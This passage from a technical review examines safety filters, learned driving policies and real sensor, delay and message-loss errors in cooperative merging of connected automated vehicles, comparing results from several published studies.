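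Researchers have tried such filters on small machines. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, used one on a Segway that estimated its state from an onboard camera. Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, built a merge about 3 m long for mobile robots. Their filter requires the condition to hold throughout a range around the last measurement that is at least as large as the measurement noise. In a deliberately difficult test, two robots came closer than the required merging distance when the filter lacked this range, but kept the distance when the filter included it.

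### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the error bound is correct. Ahmad and colleagues assume that a detector rejects every report that is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, so an attacker can add only errors that the filter allows for. If the detector misses a larger error, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a vehicle whose messages never arrive, because the filter has no condition for a vehicle missing from its input.

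Invented vehicles are a different problem because they can hold up traffic without causing a crash. In Ahmad and colleagues' design, a roadside unit gives each vehicle a trust score that starts at zero and falls sharply when the vehicle's reports break the laws of motion. Other vehicles may pass a suspected fake only if their own cameras detect nothing there, which prevents a collision if the suspected vehicle is real. The design assumes that the roadside unit is trustworthy.

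The filter also needs a correct model of how vehicles move. Deshpande and Jankovic (2025), in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated 20 CAVs merging with barrier functions and no learned policy. None of the 500 ordinary runs had a collision. In another 100 runs, one vehicle lost power and coasted towards a standstill. The other vehicles' model did not include this behaviour, and 7 of these runs ended in a collision. With a centralised version, which did not correct its predictions when a vehicle behaved unexpectedly, all 100 did.

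Finally, some action must satisfy the condition at every step, which limited braking can make impossible. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) points out that a gap can be longer than the required minimum while the vehicle is closing too fast to brake in time. The remedy is to count a state as safe only if full braking would preserve the minimum gap. Error margins make the problem worse by requiring harder braking. With errors of 5 m and 2 m/s, the filter in the headway example would require 5.5 m/s² of braking, so a vehicle that can brake at only 4 m/s² would have no acceptable action.

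### Safe-RMM: a robust controller under a learned policy

Zhang and colleagues combined barrier functions with a learned policy in a method called Safe-RMM. The policy chooses whether to change lane left or right, or stay in lane at one of several throttle settings. At each step, a model predictive controller plans a short sequence of accelerations and steering angles that follows the chosen manoeuvre as closely as possible while keeping other vehicles outside an ellipse around the CAV. The ellipse grows with the CAV's speed. The controller applies this rule to the vehicle ahead, vehicles in the lane the CAV is moving into, and vehicles arriving from a merging lane.

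The policy trains with MAPPO on correct observations only. To prepare the policy for errors, each vehicle has a second critic that estimates the lowest return that false observations could cause after each action. Training adds this estimate to the usual advantage, so the policy learns to favour actions that would still turn out well if later observations were wrong. The policy also loses reward whenever the controller cannot find a safe plan.

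The tests took place in CARLA. At an intersection, two human-driven vehicles ran a red light in front of three CAVs. On a highway, three CAVs drove behind three human-driven vehicles, one of which kept stopping and starting. Zhang and colleagues added three types of error to the observed positions and speeds of other vehicles, presumably in metres and metres per second:

- a random error between −3 and 3;
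- a nearly constant error of about 3.5 to 5.5, in either direction, in the data about some vehicles throughout the episode;
- an error of the same size in the data about all vehicles for part of the episode.

The table shows the number of collisions in 50 episodes, first at the intersection and then on the highway.

| | No errors | Random | Some vehicles | Part of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
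| Safe-RMM | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Safe-RMM without the worst-case critic | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Earlier barrier-function filter | 3 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Rule-based planner with a robust predictive controller | 2 / – | 1 / – | 3 / – | 2 / – |
| Learned policy without a filter | 33 / 35 | 41 / 34 | 36 / 38 | 30 / 38 |

Safe-RMM had no collisions in any condition. Having no collisions in 50 episodes is compatible with a collision rate of up to 5.8%, and pooling all 400 episodes lowers this limit to about 0.7%.

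The unfiltered policy crashed in 33 of 50 intersection episodes with correct data, and in 30 to 41 across all conditions. Even the largest rise, to 41 under random errors, could be chance. The filter therefore mostly compensated for a policy that drove badly with or without observation errors. The comparison may also understate what learning alone can do, because the paper does not list the unfiltered policy among its three trained models. If Zhang and colleagues trained that policy with a filter and then removed the filter, it never had to learn to avoid collisions by itself.

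Safe-RMM had no collisions with or without the worst-case critic, so the safety came from the controller. The critic improved efficiency at the intersection, where it raised the return by 3–4%, but made almost no difference on the highway. A robust predictive controller was not enough to prevent collisions under a rule-based planner, which had 8 in 200 episodes. The difference between this and Safe-RMM's zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Safe-RMM's policy was trained together with its controller, so it probably learned to avoid situations where the controller had no safe plan.

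The results do not show how much the error margins contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the same controller without them. They also give no value for the controller's error bound, so it is unclear whether the test errors stayed within it. As printed, the controller's optimisation problem refers to the ordinary barrier condition instead of the robust one, although this may be a slip. Neither scenario is an on-ramp, where a CAV has to find a gap before its lane ends.

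### A filter that always has a safe action left

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) addresses the case in which no available action satisfies the barrier condition. This happens because ordinary conditions cover only the next step or two. Suppose a condition lets the margin shrink by up to 20% in each 0.1 s step. A car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h covers 1.39 m per step, so the condition does not require braking until the margin is down to about 7 m, but the car needs 16 m to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s².

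For each proposed action, the filter by Xu and colleagues predicts how the vehicles would move if they took that action now and then braked fully along their routes. Stopping from 50 km/h takes at most 26 steps. The filter accepts the action only if the vehicles would stay clear of one another and of the lane edges until they stop. If an action passed this check at the previous step, full braking is still safe now, so at least one acceptable action always exists, a property called recursive feasibility. Xu and colleagues proved that vehicles starting from a state where full braking is safe do not collide at any of the filter's time steps, whatever actions the policy proposes.

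Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step and computes its own action. Two vehicles might otherwise each use all the space between them, so the filter divides it in advance and gives the larger share to the vehicle approaching the other.

For the main test, Xu and colleagues took ten policies from an early stage of training, when they still drove fast and crashed often. They ran these policies in a simulated roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, testing each filter for a total of 14 vehicle-hours. Collisions include contact with lane edges, which was the most common failure for most of the one-step filters.

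| | Collisions per km | Runs that left the provably safe states | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles arriving per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Earlier filter with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Full braking whenever the check fails | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
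| Filter of Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filter in the table used the same exact vehicle shapes as the new one, so its collisions came from the short look-ahead. Replacing every rejected action with full braking was just as safe but made vehicles brake fully about 20 times as often. The new filter took 12.6 ms per step, within the 100 ms available.

The proof assumes exact observations. All vehicles must be CAVs that share their true states without loss or delay, and the filter keeps them only 10 cm apart. Position errors of several metres would void the guarantee, and a delay of a single step could too. Xu and colleagues did not test the filter with either errors or delays. A version of the filter for imperfect data would have to predict each vehicle's braking from every position and speed it might really have.

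Because the proof holds for any policy, false data that reached only the policy could cause delays but not a collision. But in most cooperative designs, the filter and the policy would depend on the same radio messages, so one false message could make both fail.

### Whether filters slow traffic down

In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, Safe-RMM had a higher efficiency score than the policy without a filter, partly because a crashed vehicle makes no further progress. The score counts only speed and progress towards the destination. At the intersection with correct data, Safe-RMM scored 162.9 and the unfiltered policy 148.4. The difference was larger on the highway (162.0 against 74.1). A filter that brakes early and refuses short gaps would be expected to slow traffic down, and the earlier filter did, scoring 65.7 in the same intersection test.

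In the study by Xu and colleagues, the filter raised the number of vehicles that arrived by 38%, again partly by preventing crashes. They also made a more demanding comparison, with careful drivers, by replacing 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of a German roundabout with simulated CAVs, whose policies had trained further with the filter on. Over 115 km, the CAVs had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14%, from 12.0 s to 10.3 s, but the ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk.

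Training with the filter also reduced the need for it. Xu and colleagues subtracted reward whenever the filter changed an action, and the share of changed actions fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. After this training, the policies collided 0.04 times per km without the filter, compared with 0.89 before.

The evidence on merging itself comes from controllers without a learned policy. Deshpande and Jankovic's vehicles merged 3.5% faster than vehicles that had to merge in order of arrival, though both groups used barrier functions and had correct data. Sabouni and colleagues come closest to measuring how much error margins slow vehicles down. In their simulations, average travel time was about 3.5% longer with margins (15.53 s against 15.01 s in most settings). These margins also covered the vehicles' movement between updates, so not all of the extra time was due to measurement error.

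Large errors would probably reduce the time savings much more. Most of the time saved at the roundabout came from entering shorter gaps. The CAVs had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle 1.39 s away, while human drivers needed 3.89 s for the same chance. If the circulating vehicle appears to drive at 8.8 m/s, but its observed position and speed may be wrong by the average errors from the four-vehicle merge, a CAV would have to observe a gap of about 3.0 s to be sure of 1.39 s. By this rough estimate, it would lose more than half of its advantage over human drivers but could still enter shorter gaps than they do.

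## Evidence from real vehicles, sensors and radio links

The margin a vehicle needs depends on how wrong its observations are in practice. The simulated position errors range from under 3 m to more than 9 m, and the delays from 10 ms to 2 s. Real sensors and radio links could plausibly produce most of these position errors if the vehicle treats every message as current. The errors are much too large to be realistic for a vehicle that corrects for the age of its messages. The simulated speed errors are harder to justify in either case.

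### How a position gets into a message

In a cooperative merge, a vehicle often learns where its neighbours are from broadcasts. Each car calculates and broadcasts its own position, or a roadside unit detects the car and broadcasts a position for it. Tsukada, Oi and colleagues (2020) built a roadside system in *Networked Roadside Perception Units for Autonomous Driving*. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, observes an intersection, and software groups the reflections into objects and sends their positions to nearby cars.

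A car with such a scanner can also locate itself by matching its scans to a stored three-dimensional map, which Tsukada and colleagues describe as generally accurate to within 10 cm. Ordinary satellite positioning is typically off by a few metres, and by more between tall buildings. The position of a detected object depends on the position of whoever detects it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix}_{\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix}_{\text{reporter}} + R(\alpha) \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

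Here $x$ and $y$ are the object's coordinates relative to the reporter, and $R(\alpha)$ rotates them by the reporter's heading $\alpha$. The position error caused by a wrong heading therefore grows with distance. If a roadside unit's recorded orientation is wrong by 1°, every car 100 m away appears 1.7 m to one side, which is about half a lane. Most merging simulations assume that each car's reported lane is always correct.

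The scanner adds its own error because it detects only the surfaces that face it. If it detects only the back of a 4.5 m long car, the centre of the reflections is about 2 m behind the centre of the car. Software can correct for this given the vehicle's length, but the messages of Tsukada and colleagues contained only position, speed and a time stamp.

Data that cars report about themselves has different weaknesses. The first European production cars with V2X broadcast accurate speeds, accelerations and headings, but their positions are less accurate, mainly along the direction of travel. One likely reason is the delay between measuring a position and timestamping it. In 0.1 s, a car travelling at 25 m/s moves 2.5 m along the road but does not move sideways.

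Standards set requirements for the vehicle that sends the data. In the United States, SAE's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (2026) covers light vehicles that broadcast basic safety messages. Its companion, *Vehicle Level Validation Test Procedures for V2V Safety Communications*, includes separate tests of data accuracy in a moving vehicle and of hard braking. In Europe, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2020) specifies position and timing requirements. A car that meets every requirement can still appear in the wrong place to nearby vehicles if its messages arrive late or not at all.

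### Delay and loss on a real link

The usual figure of about 100 ms for the delay from a roadside unit to a vehicle comes from experiments by Tsukada and colleagues. They measured the delays indoors, with two radio routers about 3 m apart on a desk, although Tabrizian and colleagues cite the figure as the result of field experiments. Computers replayed lidar recordings from a university campus, and the roadside unit sent an average of 57 messages per second.

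The average delay was 70.7 ms. Detecting and locating the objects took about 80% of it, so a faster radio would shorten the delay only slightly. Delays reached about 80 ms for detection, 20 ms for the radio link and 3 ms for each of the two cable connections. Timing started once a lidar scan was complete. At ten scans per second, some reflections in a scan may already have been almost 100 ms old by then.

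For the outdoor test, a car drove around the campus at about 3 km/h for 1,000 s, and the researchers measured only how many messages arrived. Over 80% arrived when the car was 30 m from the unit with a clear line of sight. The share fell with distance, behind buildings and in a dip in the road, and in some places no messages arrived. The test used a slow car and ordinary Wi-Fi in a mode that Japanese rules allow, so the percentages may not apply to highway speeds or to other radio systems. The loss at 30 m with a clear line of sight was below 20%, which is the lower of the two loss rates that Fan and Chung simulated.

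Heavy radio traffic can cause both delay and loss. Tsukada and colleagues simulated 49 connected roadside units in Tokyo, which sent radio messages about vehicles that they or other units had detected. Each message took 0.2885 ms of radio time on average, so the channel could carry about 3,470 per second. If every unit reports 15 vehicles ten times a second, the units generate 7,350 messages per second. In the simulation, nearly half of the messages were lost, and the rest took about 290 ms to arrive, the time needed to clear a full queue of 1,000 messages.

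Giving priority to nearby units solved much of the problem, as all messages from within 450 m then arrived, with a delay of up to 100 ms. Without such a rule, the data would be worst in dense traffic, when merging is hardest. But the merging simulations usually set loss and delay independently of the number of vehicles on the road.

### Irregular messages on a perfect link

Even if no message is lost, updates do not arrive at regular intervals. Under the European rules that Kherroubi describes, a station reports a detected object again after 0.1 to 1 s, sooner if it has moved more than 4 m or changed its speed by more than 0.5 m/s. A new object or a change in heading of more than 4° also triggers a message. For a single car at constant speed, and a station that checks every 0.1 s, the rules have the following effect:

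| Speed of the car | Time between messages | Distance driven in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 0.2 s | 6.0 m |
| 25 m/s | 0.2 s | 5.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.9 s | 4.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.0 m |

The position error between messages is therefore similar over a wide range of speeds, but the time between messages varies. A policy trained with an update every 0.1 s would receive the same observation nine times in a row from a neighbour in slow traffic. If it relied on changes in position, it might treat a slowly moving car as stationary.

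Cars that report on themselves send cooperative awareness messages, which in Europe follow ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026). These messages also come at irregular intervals, from 0.1 to 1 s. Bauder et al. (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*, studied how often connected Volkswagen cars send them, what triggers them and how the cars change their pseudonyms. A pseudonym is a temporary identity that makes a car harder to track. When a neighbouring car changes its pseudonym, it seems to disappear and a different car seems to appear in the same place. This could interrupt a fault detector like that of Shi and colleagues, which relies on a record of each neighbour's past motion.

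### Simulated errors beside measured ones

The position errors caused by delay and irregular updates add up. Suppose a neighbour drives at 25 m/s and sends a message every 0.2 s, which takes 0.07 s to arrive. Its latest known position is then 0.17 s old on average, and the car has moved 4.3 m since. Just before the next message arrives, the error is 6.8 m. If that message is lost, the error reaches 11.8 m before the following one arrives.

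These figures allow position errors to be compared with delays. The table converts each simulated position error into the age of uncorrected data that would cause it at 25 m/s.

| Test | Simulated error | Equivalent age of data | Comparable real condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kherroubi | average delay of 10–90 ms | 0.01–0.09 s | ordinary delay |
| Zhang and colleagues, random errors | up to 3 m | up to 0.12 s | ordinary delay |
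| Zhang and colleagues, lasting errors | 4–5 m | 0.16–0.20 s | ordinary delay and time between messages |
| Shi and colleagues, adversary | 9.10 m on average | 0.36 s | one lost message |
| Tabrizian and colleagues | delay of up to 2.0 s | up to 2.0 s | overload or loss of contact |

Zhang and colleagues do not state units, so the table assumes metres. By this comparison, their random position errors and Kherroubi's delays are typical of normal operation. The adversary's errors are a stress test, though not an absurd one for a vehicle that simply uses the last position it received. Tabrizian and colleagues set their stress-test limit at 2.0 s to cover overloaded computers, repeated transmissions and messages that pass through several stations. Kherroubi's highest loss rate, 90%, is also a stress test compared with the campus drive, at least where the car had a clear line of sight.

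Short delays cause much less error if the vehicle uses the time stamp to move each neighbour forward at its last known speed. Even if the neighbour started to brake at 4 m/s² just after the last message, the predicted position would be wrong by only 0.15 m after 0.27 s and 0.44 m after 0.47 s. Most of the remaining error would come from the original measurement. Errors of 9 m would then require badly wrong positioning, an attacker or a long loss of contact. After 2.0 s, the same prediction would be wrong by 8 m, so this simple correction would not be enough for the delays in the test by Tabrizian and colleagues.

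The correction depends on synchronised clocks. *Enhanced Perception for Autonomous Vehicles at Obstructed Intersections* describes synchronising a roadside computer and a car's computer over the network before comparing their time stamps. A 50 ms difference between the clocks adds 1.25 m of error to the position of a neighbouring vehicle travelling at 25 m/s.

Large speed errors are less plausible. The adversary of Shi and colleagues shifted speeds by 3.46 m/s on average, but a car braking at 4 m/s² takes almost 0.9 s to slow down by that much. Under the European rules, the car would send a message every 0.2 s, so at least four in a row would have to be lost to produce an error that large. If losses were independent and 20% of messages were lost, this would happen in about one in 600 such braking manoeuvres.

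Zhang and colleagues test speed errors of 4 to 5 m/s that last a whole episode, which would require a broken sensor or an attacker. They also add the same number to position and speed, although real position errors are often large while the speed is nearly correct. This matters for evaluating defences because a fault detector trained on errors in both quantities may rely on the speed error to recognise a false position, and that speed error could be absent in real data.

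### Errors that occur together

Real and simulated errors differ in more than size. Late data place every moving neighbour too far back at every step, whereas each error in the tests of Shi and colleagues affected only one vehicle's data about one neighbour. As in the example of vehicles A and B, a delay that affects both vehicles can make each calculate that it should go first.

Satellite positioning receivers near each other share some of their error, such as the part caused by the atmosphere. If two cars both appear 3 m too far north, the calculated distance between them is still correct. But if one of them instead locates itself by matching lidar scans to a map, the calculated distance is off by the full 3 m. A fleet with mixed equipment could therefore have larger errors in the distances between its cars than a fleet in which every car uses the same, less accurate method.

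The lasting errors that Zhang and colleagues studied are the closest to such patterns, because some of them affected the data about all vehicles at once. But none of these tests included an on-ramp, so they do not show how a shared bias would affect a merging fleet.

Lost messages also cluster. Tabrizian and colleagues note that curves, overpasses and dense traffic often block the line of sight between vehicles at on-ramps. If an obstacle cuts off the radio link for 50 m, a car at 25 m/s receives nothing for 2 s and misses about ten messages in a row. If each message had an independent 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. The tests by Kherroubi and by Fan and Chung treat losses as independent, so they contain almost no gaps this long unless the loss rate is very high.

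The test by Tabrizian and colleagues with bursts of congestion is more realistic in this respect. The network is congested about a third of the time, and during those periods each delay is between 1.0 and 2.0 s. In normal periods, delays are up to 0.5 s, which is harsher than the desk measurements. The researchers leave lost messages, noisy sensors and missed vehicles to future work.

### One compromised participant in recorded traffic

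In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share processed sensor data, not just positions, and each receiver combines this data with its own to detect the traffic around it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, tested how much harm one compromised participant can do. Part of their evidence comes from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by two connected vehicles and two roadside units with lidars and cameras.

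The table shows the average precision of five designs that combined lidar data from vehicles and roadside units, at the lower of two attack strengths. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports ones that are not there. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true one overlap in at least half of the space they cover together. For a 4.5 m long car, that allows an error of at most 1.5 m along its length.

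| Design | No attack | One participant compromised |
|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.744 | 0.290 |
| STAMP | 0.720 | 0.340 |
| CodeFilling | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.771 | 0.153 |
| UniTrans | 0.746 | 0.089 |

All five designs performed about equally well without an attack, so ordinary accuracy did not predict which would withstand false data. CodeFilling, which reduces every message to entries from a fixed list of codes, performed almost as well under attack. With HEAL and STAMP, the attack hid 52–61% of the vehicles that the receiver would otherwise have detected, and with UniTrans it hid 85–87%. Many of the hidden vehicles were within range of the receiver's own sensors, so merging false shared data into its perception can make a vehicle miss a car that it would have detected alone.

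In these recordings, the receiver could have ignored the compromised participant with almost no loss of precision. Leaving out that participant's data changed the average precision by at most 0.011 when there was no attack. Shared data could help more where a wall or a truck hides the traffic on the other road, which is the main reason for sharing sensor data at a merge.

Authentication does not prevent a compromised vehicle from sending false messages. The vehicle-to-vehicle radio rules that the US government proposed in the Federal Register (2017) include signed messages and misbehaviour reporting. A signature proves that a message comes from an authorised sender, but a compromised vehicle can still be authorised. Receivers also need to check the content against other evidence, which is hardest for areas that only the sender can observe.

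Even without an attack, HEAL produced 4.6 false detections per frame, although some may have been real vehicles detected in the wrong place. This matters for merging because it means that missed and invented vehicles, which do not fit the additive error model, occur in normal operation as well as under attack.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured detection but not its effect on driving. A vehicle missed in one frame may be detected in the next, a tenth of a second later, and a tracker could estimate its position in the missed frame. Average precision does not show how long any single vehicle stayed undetected, so these results cannot be converted into a collision rate.

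### From recordings to physical vehicles

Recorded traffic does not react to the vehicle under test. If a false observation makes the vehicle brake, the cars behind it drive on as they did in the recording. Simulators solve this problem but usually take only the traffic from real data. Tabrizian and colleagues, for example, drew the delays in their Highway 101 tests from chosen probability distributions. A simulator could also replay measured delays, losses and missed detections in their original order, which would preserve how they cluster.

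In the campus drive by Tsukada and colleagues, the radio link and its losses were real, but the car's planning software did not use the messages. At 3 km/h, a car moves only 8 cm in 100 ms, so the delay would have had little effect even on a policy that used them. Tsukada and colleagues measured losses as they occurred and did not inject false positions.

Shi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Tabrizian and colleagues and Kherroubi all tested their policies only in simulation. Kherroubi names small-scale testbeds or dedicated test areas as the next step, and Tabrizian and colleagues plan to validate their method with field data. Sabouni and colleagues tested merging with robots that acted on imperfect measurements, but the robots used a conventional controller and the track was too short for an error of 9 m to occur.
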